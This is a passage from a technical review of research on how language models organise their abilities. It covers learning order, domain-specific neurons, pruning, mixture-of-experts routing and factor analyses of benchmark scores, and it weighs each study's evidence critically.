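For squares that do not affect the next move, the direct signal is indistinguishable from zero, and most of the influence seems to come from shared weights. This would explain why other researchers found the model's representation of the board fragile. The model represents those squares less reliably because one of the three signals is missing.

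Small language models trained on children's stories relied on pre-caching too. Without it, their loss was 3.29 instead of 2.53, and the typical probability they assigned to the correct token was about 4% instead of 8%. But models trained without pre-caching represented parts of speech and other simple syntax just as well, because those features directly help predict the next token. Pre-caching contributed to a feature that tracks how far into the story a passage is, starting partway through training.

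Training a large model twice would take too much compute, so for Google's Gemma 2 2B the researchers used an approximation. They removed one feature at a time and compared the effect on the next prediction with the effect on later ones. Features related to code and other formal text more often had extreme ratios between the two effects, in either direction. The approximation holds only near the final weights, so it does not show how these features arose.

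It also found, unexpectedly, that the features with the most effect on later predictions were slightly worse than other features at revealing which tokens were coming up to five positions ahead. Rofin and colleagues conclude that a model's apparent foresight comes mainly from the overlap between what helps predict the next token and what helps predict later ones. That may be true on average, but it does not rule out planning in special cases, such as the rhymes that Lindsey and colleagues traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

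### Whether simple tasks come before combined ones

If the same structures form in run after run, abilities might also appear in the same order from model to model. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* tests this with 53 simple tasks and 38 composite tasks built from them. For example, one simple task turns "run" into "running", another changes letters to capitals, and a composite of the two turns "run" into "RUNNING". The researchers tested ten models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion weights, at about 20 checkpoints each. They counted a task as learned at the first checkpoint where the model reached at least 80% accuracy.

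All the models learned to copy first, along with working out whom a pronoun refers to in simple cases. Changes of case followed, then word forms, translation and finally multi-step problems. Across pairs of models, the rank correlation between their orders averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. It was 0.87 for two models trained on very different mixtures, one mainly of code and the other mainly of ordinary language.

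Part of this agreement comes from the scoring. Tasks that a model never learned tie for last place in its ranking, so the rankings of two models that fail the same tasks match on those tasks. The agreement also depends on counting a task as learned at a fixed accuracy. When the researchers instead used 80% of each model's own best score on the task, the average correlation fell to 0.50. They argue that a fixed accuracy is better because a weak model can reach most of its own best score without being able to do the task.

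The evidence that components come before composites is weaker. In 54 of 76 cases, the composite task reached the threshold no earlier than its components. In 19 cases it came before one component, and in three before both. Ties count in favour of the hypothesis, and with only 20 checkpoints, tasks learned at different times can easily tie. The composite task would also lag somewhat without any dependence between the skills. If a model had 85% accuracy on each of two steps and its errors were independent, it would get only about 72% of the combined answers right, so it would pass both simple tasks and fail the composite one. Composite tasks are probably also rarer in text, and in Minniti and colleagues' parity experiments, frequency alone could reverse the order.

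The researchers also predicted the learning curves of held-out composite tasks. They represented each task by the model's internal activity when it answers correctly, and estimated the missing curve from tasks with similar activity. On average, the estimates explained 68% to 84% of the variation in a curve, depending on the model. When they used only the simple tasks, the average error rose by 13.5 percentage points, so the composite tasks share something that their components do not capture. This method reconstructs how a model learned a task it can already do. It needs correct answers to that task and learning curves from the same model, so it cannot forecast what an unfinished model will learn next.

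The paper does not run the stronger test of using the order from some models to forecast the order in another. The correlations suggest that such a forecast would get the broad sequence right (copying, then translation, then multi-step arithmetic) for a new model trained with a conventional recipe. It would probably do worse for a model of very different size, since the lowest correlation was between the 13-billion-weight OLMo-2 and the smallest Pythia. Forecasting when each ability appears would be harder. Rofin and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Tigges and colleagues in which circuits formed after similar numbers of training steps in models of different sizes, but Baherwani and colleagues found that emergence times in Pythia varied with both size and seed.

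## Where finished language models keep different abilities

The checkpoint studies mostly followed small models. For models with tens of billions of weights, researchers often have only the finished network. They look for specialisation by finding which parts matter for each task and comparing the results across tasks. The results depend heavily on how many parts they compare and whether those parts are single neurons or large groups of them.

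### From one pair of sums to a set of neurons

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of prompts such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =", which differ by one digit and have the answers 101 and 102. To test a neuron, a researcher can run the model on the first prompt but give that neuron the value it had on the second. If the model's preference for 101 over 102 weakens, the neuron was helping to produce the right answer. This is a form of ablation that feeds misleading information through the neuron instead of switching it off.

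The models in this study have between 1.3 and 2.5 million feed-forward neurons, so testing each one separately would take over a million runs per pair. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from a gradient. Let $M$ be the model's score for 101 minus its score for 102, before it turns the scores into probabilities. The estimate for neuron $i$, whose activation is $z_i$, is

$$\text{attribution}_i = \left(z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}}\right)\frac{\partial M}{\partial z_i}$$

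Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2.0 on the first prompt and 0.5 on the second, and each unit of activation raises $M$ by 0.4. Its attribution is (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.6. A neuron that reacts strongly to the changed digit still scores zero if nothing later in the network uses its output to choose the answer. A neuron also scores zero if it has the same activation on both prompts, even if the model needs it to recognise the prompt as an addition problem. The method therefore finds the neurons that distinguish one sum from another, which may be only some of the neurons that addition requires.

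The formula also assumes that a neuron's effect is proportional to the change in its activation. This is an approximation, so Han and colleagues checked their results with real ablations.

### Forty-six tasks in six models

They applied the method to 46 tasks in four domains that rely on separate brain networks in humans. Eight tasks test language, such as choosing "stand" or "stands" after "the actresses". Twenty test formal reasoning, including arithmetic, logic and short Python programs. Nine test physical reasoning, such as whether an iron chain sinks, and nine test social reasoning, such as how Ali feels after losing a competition. The six models come from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families and have 24 to 123 billion weights. They counted a model's results on a task only if the model answered both prompts correctly in at least 60% of the pairs, where guessing would give 25%.

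For each task, Han and colleagues kept the 0.1% of neurons with the highest attributions, which came to 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model. They compared tasks with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of neurons in both sets by the number in either. The index averaged 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. At these averages, in the model with the smallest sets, two tasks in the same domain would share about 300 of their 1,311 neurons, and two in different domains would share about 76. Two random sets of this size would share one or two. Tasks in different domains therefore share many more neurons than chance would produce, partly because the important neurons cluster in the same middle and late layers.

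In the ablations, the researchers tested whether the neurons for one task also matter for another. For example, they ran the model on "86 + 15 =" with the top neurons for a logic task set to their values from "86 + 16 =". Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks were in the same domain and 2.5 points when they were not.

| Domain | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost on the domain's own tasks | Accuracy lost on other domains' tasks |
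|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

Formal reasoning has the most tasks and supplies about two thirds of the same-domain pairs, so it dominates the averages. Nine of its 20 tasks are also close variants of one another, such as sums in digits and sums in words. Weighting each domain equally lowers the average loss within a domain from 25.9 points to 19.1. For social reasoning, the difference between social tasks and the others was not statistically significant, so the evidence for a separate set of social neurons comes mainly from overlap.

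Across the models, overlap within domains was 3.5 to 5.9 times as high as overlap between them, and the pairs of tasks that overlapped most were largely the same from model to model. In a single example, the researchers asked one of the Qwen models how heat ageing changes a rubber band. The model got the physics right but made grammatical errors when they turned off its language neurons, and it wrote grammatically but got the physics wrong when they turned off its physical-reasoning neurons.

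### Controls for wording and format

Tasks in one domain also use similar words, which could produce overlapping neurons without any shared reasoning. To test this, Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on GPT-2, which has 124 million weights. It answered 77% of the language pairs correctly but only 3% to 9% of the reasoning pairs, mostly because it gave the same answer a higher probability for both prompts. GPT-2's neurons separated language from the three kinds of reasoning but did not clearly separate those three from each other, so the prompts alone are not enough to produce all four groups.

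This control is weaker than it looks because attribution patching has little to trace in a model that barely responds to the difference between two prompts. It would fail to find reasoning groups in such a model, whatever the reason for the overlap in larger models. Earlier checkpoints of one of the large models, from before it could do the tasks, would be a closer comparison.

The other control compares neuron overlap with the similarity of the prompts. The researchers had an algorithm sort the tasks into four groups and measured how well these matched the four domains, on a scale where chance gives 0 and a perfect match gives 1. Grouping by shared neurons scored 0.78. Grouping by the similarity of the prompts' sentences scored 0.39, and simpler measures of wording scored between 0.04 and 0.36. Sharing a domain still predicted neuron overlap after adjusting for similarity, but the effect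 was much smaller when adjusting for sentence similarity (0.14) than for the simpler measures (0.38 to 0.47). Meaning and wording probably account for a good part of the overlap, but not all of it. Because the algorithm had to produce exactly four groups, this test can't show whether three or six would fit better.

Format is harder to rule out. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, with two worked examples before the question, and the attributions come from the last position before the answer. Some shared neurons may therefore respond to the template rather than the physics.

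### How far this supports a modular architecture

A model's organisation is modular if related tasks rely on shared parts and unrelated tasks on separate ones. The top 0.1% of neurons fit this definition fairly well, but the separation weakens as the comparison includes more neurons. The last three columns of the table below show the Jaccard index converted into the share of one task's neurons that also appear in the other task's set.

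| Neurons kept per task | Jaccard, same domain | Jaccard, different domains | Shared, same domain | Shared, different domains | Shared by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 23% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Top 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 23% | 6% | 0.1% |
| Top 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 18% | 9% | 1% |
| Top 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 25% | 19% | 5% |

Han and colleagues explain that less important neurons are less specialised, and that large sets overlap more by chance. Chance accounts for little of the overlap here, because two random sets that each contain 5% of the neurons would have a Jaccard index of about 2.6%, far below the 10.2% for different domains. So domains do share many of the neurons with moderate influence.

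The ablations show the same thing. In one Qwen model with 32 billion weights, interfering with the top 5% of a domain's neurons lowered accuracy on a task by 43.0 points when the neurons belonged to the task's own domain, and by 16.6 points when they belonged to another. Removing a domain on this scale would therefore also damage the model's other abilities.

The effect also depends on how the researchers alter the neurons. When they set the top 0.1% of neurons to zero in the same model, accuracy on other tasks in the domain fell by 8.5 points for language, 6.2 for formal reasoning, 3.7 for physical reasoning and 1.5 for social reasoning. Setting the neurons to misleading values lowered accuracy several times as much. The top neurons can therefore push the model towards a wrong answer, but it still performs fairly well without them, so much of each ability must lie elsewhere.

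The method may also exaggerate the separation. Attribution patching misses any neuron that behaves identically on both prompts in a pair. Neurons that do general work, such as recognising that a question needs a one-word answer, are likely to behave this way, and they are the neurons that different domains would be most expected to share. The study also leaves out attention heads and earlier positions in the prompt. Béna and Goodman's small networks show that dense wiring within modules and a division of labour between them are separate properties. Han and colleagues have evidence only about the division of labour, because they do not measure the connections between neurons.

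Their results show that large models have a small set of neurons with strong, domain-specific effects. "Modular architecture" is too strong a description of the whole network, because most of it was either not covered by this evidence or found to be partly shared.

Han and colleagues argue that brains and language models arrived at the same organisation independently, much as birds and bats both evolved wings. They suggest that separate neurons keep different computations from interfering with one another. Saving energy cannot be the reason in a language model, because the loss does not penalise active neurons. The interference explanation is plausible and fits the theories of sharing and separation in small networks, but they did not test it. Brains and language models are also less independent than birds and bats, because people wrote the text that the models learned from. Many of the 46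 tasks have never been tested in brain scans, so the assignment of tasks to brain networks is partly a hypothesis.

### Units that different social tasks share

If tasks that require similar reasoning share neurons, they should do so even when they look different. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On Emergent Social World Models* with theory of mind (working out what others believe or want) and pragmatics (understanding what a speaker means beyond the literal words). Understanding irony requires both, at least in people.

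Across 48 models with up to 72 billion weights, average accuracy on theory-of-mind tasks and average accuracy on pragmatics tasks had a correlation of 0.68. A model's theory-of-mind score also predicted its pragmatics score better than its scores on two general language tests did. These results are only weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on most others.

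The researchers therefore looked inside 20 of the models. They used stories such as one in which Tom leaves his keys in a bowl and Mia moves them to a drawer while he is out. To say where Tom will look first, a reader has to keep track of his false belief. A control story concerns a printed bus timetable that is out of date, which involves false information but nobody's beliefs. For each unit, the researchers measured the difference in activity between the two kinds of story. They then set the most responsive units to zero, at most 1% of the total, and compared the effect with that of removing equally many units that did not respond to the difference. (A unit here is one of the numbers in a layer's output, not one of the feed-forward neurons that Han and colleagues studied.)

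Removing the units that respond to beliefs lowered performance on theory of mind by 0.25 and on pragmatics by 0.30, on the scale of the statistical model. These losses were only 0.06 and 0.07 greater than the losses from removing the control units. If these estimates are on the same scale, as they appear to be, most of the damage came from removing that many units of any kind, and only about a quarter came from choosing units that respond to beliefs.

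The study did not confirm one of its predictions, that removing the responsive units would hurt pragmatics more than general language ability. The estimated difference was in the predicted direction, but its 95% interval included zero. The results also depended on how the researchers selected the units. Three of the eight selections accounted for most of the effect beyond the controls, and the selection based on stories about irony and deceit, which should have been the closest to pragmatics, was not among them. Tsvilodub and colleagues call this puzzling and describe their evidence for shared mechanisms as "suggestive", which seems right.

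The same ablations also damaged entity tracking, the ability to remember where each object is after a series of moves. Theory of mind and pragmatics may therefore share, in part, a general ability to keep track of a changing situation, which stories about beliefs often require. This does not contradict the results on the 46 tasks, where theory of mind and pragmatics would both count as social reasoning. But it suggests that domains overlap where their tasks have steps in common.

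### Skills that do not come apart cleanly

If separate neurons handled separate skills, an engineer could make a small specialist model by deleting the neurons for every other skill. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) tested whether this works, and whether training on the narrow skill alone could produce such a model instead.

One extension of the parity problem from the work on the quantization model lets subtasks combine. In each of four basic subtasks, the network must determine whether a separate group of four bits contains an odd or even number of ones. In a composite subtask, it must do the same for all 16 bits together. The composite is extremely hard to learn directly, but a network that has already learned the four basic subtasks only has to combine their results.

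When the researchers trained 40 networks on all five subtasks in equal proportions, 27 learned the composite subtask within 2 billion examples, most of them within 200 million. When they trained 40 networks on the composite subtask alone, none learned it within 2 billion examples, although these networks would have seen five times as many composite examples. For practical purposes, a network therefore needs training on the other subtasks to learn the composite one.

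Two hidden layers helped, as one would expect if the first computes the basic parities and the second combines them. With one hidden layer, only 19 of 40 networks succeeded, and learning was much slower. Broad training still beat narrow training in these shallower networks, so its advantage cannot come only from a later layer building on earlier results. Minniti and colleagues' networks could learn a child subtask without its parent when it appeared often enough in training, probably because learning it directly involved far fewer than 16 bits. Michaud and colleagues describe their task as contrived and point out that self-driving cars do not have to learn from text first.

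For the deletion test, the researchers trained networks on two families of subtasks, each with three basic subtasks and one composite, and tried to delete one composite skill while keeping the other. They removed the neurons that mattered least to the skill they wanted to keep, then trained the network a little more on that skill. Often the unwanted skill partly came back too, although the extra training did not include it, so some of the remaining neurons must have served both skills. How strongly the two skills were entangled depended on the random seed, and in some networks deletion removed the unwanted skill permanently.

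Entanglement is not necessary for good performance. The researchers trained a network further on the wanted skill with a penalty on its weights,

$$R(\theta) = \sum_{g}\sqrt{\sum_{i \in g}\theta_i^2}$$

where each group $g$ contains all the weights of one neuron. Because of the square root, the penalty can drive all the weights of unneeded neurons to zero together instead of just shrinking every neuron a little. Afterwards, the researchers could delete more neurons without losing the wanted skill, and the unwanted one did not return. The original training had not separated the skills because the loss gave it no reason to.

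They then tried to keep only the ability to predict Python code in a language model, Llama-3.2-1B. They ranked the neurons with a gradient-based score much like the one in attribution patching, deleted the lowest-ranked ones and trained the rest on more Python. After a moderate amount of this training, deleting neurons at random worked just as well as using the ranking. The ranking should have helped if the model's Python neurons were clearly separate from the others.

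The two experiments measured different things, so this result need not conflict with the results on the 46 tasks. Han and colleagues disturbed a tiny group of neurons and tested the model immediately, while Michaud and colleagues removed many neurons and let the rest adapt. Predicting Python is a broad task that includes English comments, names, numbers and logic, so many neurons may be useful for it. Michaud and colleagues did not check whether the pruned language models had lost other abilities, so this part of their study shows only that the skill they wanted to keep was widely distributed. They also say that a more sophisticated way of deleting neurons might work better.

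Pruning was still useful in practice. With the same amount of data and the same model size, pruning a general model gave better Python predictors than training a small model from scratch or training it to imitate a larger one. In a simpler test, recognising handwritten even digits, pruning could also reach 97% accuracy with a smaller network than the alternatives could.

### How a mixture-of-experts model routes tokens

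The models so far are dense, meaning that they use all their feed-forward neurons for every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides these neurons into experts and uses only a few of them at a time. In each such layer, a router gives every expert a score for the current token, picks the experts with the highest scores and turns those scores into weights. If $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$ for input $x$ and $g_i(x)$ is its weight, the layer's output is

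$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

where $g_i(x)$ is zero for every expert that the router did not pick. Suppose that four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 and the router picks two. Applying softmax to the scores of the chosen pair gives them weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the model never has to compute the other two. Mixtral, an open model from Mistral, picks two of eight experts in each layer, while DeepSeek-MoE picks six of 64.

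The design saves computation and could also encourage specialisation. An expert that the router did not pick has no effect on the prediction, so it gets no gradient from that token. If one expert is slightly better at certain tokens and the router sends it more of them, it will improve further at them. This would be the kind of feedback loop that Voss and colleagues proposed for branches in vision networks, though it does not determine which tokens belong together.

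Researchers disagree about what the experts in mixture-of-experts models specialise in. Some have found experts that receive mostly tokens from one subject, such as biology or code. Others have found that routing mostly follows the identity of the token or its grammatical role. These are easy to confuse because subjects differ in vocabulary. The token "def", for example, is common in Python and rare in medical text, so an expert that handles it would look like a specialist in code even if its processing did not depend on the surrounding program. Telling the two apart requires comparing how the same tokens are routed in different kinds of text.

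### Subject, token or narrow task

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) conclude that both sides are partly wrong and that experts specialise in narrow tasks. They gave a language model the 20 passages in which an expert made its largest contributions and asked it to describe the expert's role in one sentence. Another language model then used the description to tell passages in which that expert was active from passages in which other experts were. Most descriptions scored above 0.8 out of 1.

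In OLMoE, an open model with 64 experts per layer, one expert completes chemical suffixes such as "-amine", and another closes brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting formulas. A third works mainly on patents and legal citations, which is closer to specializing in a subject than in a text pattern. Some experts have very specific roles, such as one in a Qwen model that handles the administrative geography of Iran and one in OLMoE that expands abbreviations from role-playing games.

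The researchers wrote new sentences based on the descriptions of 30 OLMoE experts, such as "We need to address the elephant in the room" for an expert described as helping to predict "room". In most cases, the expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the expected word. When a sentence was written for a different expert, the router left the expert out about 80% of the time. The descriptions therefore predict behaviour on new text. However, they are based on cases where an expert was most active, so they may describe those cases much better than the rest of its behaviour.

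To check the conclusion without using written descriptions, Herbst and colleagues grouped OLMoE's vocabulary into clusters, varying the number from 10 to 5,000, and measured how far the words each expert promotes differ from the average for its layer. In late layers, the difference was much larger with 5,000 clusters than with 10, which they take as evidence of narrow specialisation. But splitting categories into finer ones can only increase this measure or leave it the same. Although these clusters are not exact subdivisions of each other, the measure was still likely to rise even if the experts were not narrowly specialised. The comparison with a random expert corrects for small samples but not for the effect of using finer clusters.

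They also found that single neurons inside experts are easier to interpret than neurons in dense models. Across 12 models and 58 concepts, such as parts of speech or kinds of code, one neuron in an expert was often enough to detect a concept, while dense models usually needed several. The advantage was greater in models that use a smaller fraction of their experts. Part of this advantage may come from the method, which selects the best result from every expert in every layer and tests an expert only on tokens that the router has already sent to it.

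*What Gets Activated* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found more modest specialisation. It compared routing in Mixtral, DeepSeek-MoE and Qwen-MoE on three collections of questions: emotions in television dialogue, school mathematics and the MMLU exam. Most of the active experts were generalists, and only a minority favoured one collection. The paper also identified "driver" experts, which have an unusually large effect on the output when their routing scores change. These were most influential in the middle layers.

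Multiplying the router's scores for the domain experts by a factor such as 1.2 raised accuracy by about 2 percentage points on average, and doing the same for driver experts raised it by 3. Reducing the domain experts' scores lowered Mixtral's accuracy on emotions from 51% to 43%. The measure of the experts' preferences is less reliable than these results. Hu and colleagues define it so that high values indicate a specialised expert, but then interpret low values as specialisation when they compare the models. MMLU also covers 57 subjects, so an expert that responds only to law or only to chemistry could easily look like a generalist.

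These studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. An expert that closes brackets in LaTeX will be active in many mathematical documents, but it is too narrow to be a mathematics expert and too dependent on context to be a specialist in one token. If researchers measured it on three broad collections, they might find a weak preference for one of them or no preference. How specialised an expert seems depends on whether researchers look for subjects, tokens or operations. Neither study examines how functions are distributed among the neurons within an expert.

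### Domain neurons inside mixed experts

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, measured the neurons directly in six models. They used conversation, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code, and gave each neuron an importance score for each kind of text:

$$I_i^e(D) = \left(\sum_{t \in D}\left[p^e(t)\,a_i^e(t)\right]^2\right)^{1/2}\lVert w_i^e\rVert$$

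Here $a_i^e(t)$ is the activation of neuron $i$ in expert $e$ on token $t$, $p^e(t)$ is the expert's routing weight, and $w_i^e$ contains the weights through which the neuron affects the layer's output. The score measures the size of a neuron's contributions, unlike attribution patching, which estimates their effect on a particular answer.

Zhou and colleagues selected the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer. The sets from two samples of text overlapped by 58% to 74% when the samples came from the same domain and by 15% to 24% when they came from different domains, compared with 6.25% by chance. The within-domain figures are higher than those of Han and colleagues, but the two are not comparable. Han and colleagues compared different tasks in one domain, while Zhou and colleagues compared samples of the same kind of text, so their higher figures mainly show that the measurement is repeatable.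 Zhou and colleagues also divided the number of shared neurons by the size of one set, which gives higher numbers than the Jaccard index.

The overlap between the sets depended on format as well as subject. The sets overlapped by 61% to 67% when both samples had the same subject and format, but by only 35% when one sample had multiple-choice questions and the other had longer answers on the same subject. This makes it more likely that the shared templates contributed to the overlap between physical tasks in Han and colleagues' study.

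A tenth of the experts held 53% to 84% of the domain neurons when the top 1% of neurons in a layer were selected. This concentration alone might have produced the repeatability if two samples used the same experts. The researchers therefore calculated the overlap expected if each expert contributed the same number of neurons but these were chosen at random. When the top 6.25% were selected, the real overlap was 22 to 40 percentage points higher, so the text determines both which experts matter and which neurons matter within them.

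They then considered exclusive neurons, which were in the top set for only one kind of text. An expert counted as enriched for medicine, for example, if medicine's neurons made up a significantly larger share of the exclusive neurons in that expert than in the whole layer. For a typical kind of text, 13% to 23% of the experts were enriched and held 66% to 83% of its exclusive neurons. The router also sent that kind of text to these experts more often, with median rank correlations of 0.37 to 0.67 between enrichment and routing preference. The same experts still contained neurons for other domains.

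Both sides of the dispute could have found what they did because an expert can receive more text from one subject without handling only that subject. Tokens that occur in every domain account for some of the sharing of experts between domains, as the token-based view predicts. But the difference between domains largely remained when Zhou and colleagues compared only those common tokens, so token identity alone cannot explain it. Routing weights are part of the importance score, so some agreement with routing is unsurprising. After the researchers corrected for how often the router used each expert, the correlations fell but stayed positive, at 0.16 to 0.38.

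Zhou and colleagues removed half of the experts' neurons from Qwen3, a model with about 30 billion weights, and kept the ones with the highest total importance. The smaller model scored 4% and 0.6% on two programming tests when they measured importance on 11 kinds of text, but 67% and 63% when they measured it on five kinds that require written answers. The choice of neurons clearly mattered here, unlike in Llama-3.2-1B after pruning and further training.

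### Neurons that keep changing after experts settle

Earlier research found that routing stabilises early in pretraining. Zhou and colleagues checked whether the same is true of neurons, using checkpoints of OLMoE and a similar model, OpenMoE. They ranked the neurons in each layer by importance, then ranked the experts by the sum of their neurons' scores.

| Median rank correlation between neighbouring checkpoints | Neurons | Experts |
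|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| OpenMoE | 0.84 | 0.92 |

Small changes between checkpoints added up, so the rank correlation between the first and last pretraining checkpoints was only 0.34 for neurons in OLMoE and 0.45 for those in OpenMoE. Some difference between neurons and experts was expected, because an expert's score is the sum of many neurons' scores, and opposite changes cancel out. But random fluctuation can't explain all of the neuron changes. When the researchers remeasured the neurons with the largest 1% of changes in OLMoE on different text, 89% had changed in the same direction.

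The neurons also reorganised when routing was nearly constant. The researchers selected 240 cases in OLMoE where at most 5% of the routing load had moved between experts but the neuron correlation was below 0.90. Both conditions also held on new text in 209 of these cases. Yet the overall division between domains appeared early. After 20 billion tokens of training, the neuron sets already overlapped far more within domains than between them, and this remained true as individual neurons became more or less important.

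Most of this reorganisation ended with pretraining. The first round of instruction fine-tuning still changed the neuron rankings noticeably, with correlations of 0.97 in OLMoE and 0.85 in Instella, another open model. After that, the median correlations were above 0.99.

### What counts as specialised

Neurons are specialised to different degrees, and the degree depends on which abilities are compared. By Han and colleagues' test, a neuron is specialised if it is essential for distinguishing 101 from 102 but irrelevant to judging whether an iron chain sinks. The test does not cover a neuron that helps with every sum in the same way. Anyone who claims that a model has "arithmetic neurons" therefore needs to specify how many neurons they mean and what happens to the model's other abilities without them.

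An attention head is easier to describe by its operation than by the subject matter it handles. Wang and colleagues' two induction heads, for example, performed the same operation but differed in emphasis. Knowing a head's operation may not be enough to predict when it matters, because different examples of the same task can depend on different heads, as they often did in Pythia. The evidence from the 46 tasks and from experts does not cover heads, so it is unknown whether the heads of large models divide by domain as their most influential neurons do.

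An expert's specialisation can mean either the tokens it receives or what it does with them. For example, the router may send an expert mostly medical text because that expert handles Latin word endings, which would also make it useful for botany. Routing statistics alone would not reveal this. Researchers would need to test the expert's effect on both kinds of text, because an expert contains many neurons that may not all have the same function.

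## Benchmark surveys of how abilities vary across models

Surveys of benchmark scores mostly find that models that do well on one ability tend to do well on others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was only a little lower for benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding (0.68), than for benchmarks from the same category (0.79). Abilities vary together across models even though Han and colleagues found that interfering with the neurons that matter most for formal reasoning in large models barely changed accuracy in other domains.

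### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis estimates how many underlying differences between models could account for a table of scores. The idea comes from the psychologist Charles Spearman, who noticed in 1904 that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and proposed "general intelligence" as the reason. In this invented example, four models take four tests.

| | Mathematics | Vision | Coding | Office tasks | Average |
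|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 20 | 12 | 28 | 20 | 20 |
| Model 2 | 48 | 56 | 24 | 32 | 40 |
| Model 3 | 44 | 52 | 68 | 76 | 60 |
| Model 4 | 88 | 80 | 80 | 72 | 80 |

A related method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation, then the one that captures the most of the remaining variation. Here the first component weights all four tests equally, so it ranks the models by their average scores, and it accounts for 84% of the variance. The second contrasts mathematics and vision with coding and office tasks, and accounts for 13%. It captures the difference between Model 2, which scores 24 points higher on the first pair of tests than on the second, and Model 3, which scores 24 points lower.

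Factor analysis in the strict sense also separates what the tests share from what is peculiar to each one. After rescaling every test to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, it treats the score of model $i$ on test $j$ as

$$z_{ij} = \lambda_j\, g_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $g_i$ is the model's position on the factor, $\lambda_j$ is the test's loading, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is everything specific to that test, including luck. If the specific parts are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should have a correlation of 0.72, and the factor accounts for 81% of the variance on one and 64% on the other. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, prefer this method because a single odd test with a large spread can dominate a principal component.

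The number of factors to keep is partly a matter of judgement. A common rule is to keep only components that account for more variance than one average test, which accounts for 25% in the example. An analyst who followed this rule would keep the first component and discard the real difference between Models 2 and 3. Another method, parallel analysis, is to keep the components that account for more variance than those found in random data of the same size.

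### One factor in 156 models

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) applied factor analysis to the scores of 156 language models on ten widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis indicated a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on this factor, so it explains at least 58% of the variance in each benchmark's scores.

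Other data also show a single factor accounting for much of the variance, though the percentages differ. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that the first principal component accounted for 90% of the variance among 19 models on five benchmarks. It also cites a 2024 analysis of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac, in which a general factor accounted for about 66%. In human test batteries, the first component typically accounts for 40% to 60%.

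A general factor can only summarise abilities that the benchmarks test. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten recent models three tests adapted from neuropsychology, and the combined score had a correlation of 0.86 with the models' average on 11 standard benchmarks. But the correlation was only 0.09 for one of the tests, in which the model has to complete a pattern of shapes in a picture. Ten models are too few to establish that this ability is independent of the others, but the result suggests that a factor with high loadings on many benchmarks might have a low loading on another.

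### Why other studies find more factors

In 2023, Burnell and colleagues found three factors in the scores of 29 models, which they called reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts this with the single factor that Ilić and Gignac found. It says such conflicts arise because the studies did not meet certain preconditions. One is a set of tests broad enough to cover most relevant abilities, which psychologists took decades to assemble for people.

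Maimon and colleagues tested 60 models on 44 tasks and kept eight factors, enough to account for 85% of the variance. The factors include long-document comprehension, social and ethical judgement, and graduate-level reasoning. They acknowledge that eight is not a uniquely correct number, but some of the groupings are still informative. For example, two collections of factual questions ended up on different factors, apparently because one requires physics derivations and the other requires finding evidence in a text.

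How the scores are processed can affect the results as much as which tests are chosen. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) analysed 4,395 models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning and language problems. A standard analysis produced one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the shared variance. But scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve as models improve, so the same gain in ability adds many points in the middle of the range and few near chance or a perfect score. When Kearns transformed the scores to correct for this and included model size in the analysis, three large factors appeared, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance.

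Kearns's conclusion that the general factor was an illusion produced by model size seems too strong. The transformation alone, without model size, gave almost the same three factors (41%, 37% and 14%), so the change apparently came from straightening the curves. All three factors also rise with model size, so a model high on one is likely to be high on the others.

In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six possible structures on more than 4,000 models from the same leaderboard and tested how well each predicted held-back answers. They scored the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of right and wrong answers. One general factor alone scored 0.90. A general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark scored 0.95 and had the smallest average error of the six. The most flexible structure matched the observed correlations best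 but scored only 0.77 on the held-back answers, a sign that it had fitted noise. On this evidence, the best description has one large factor and several smaller ones.

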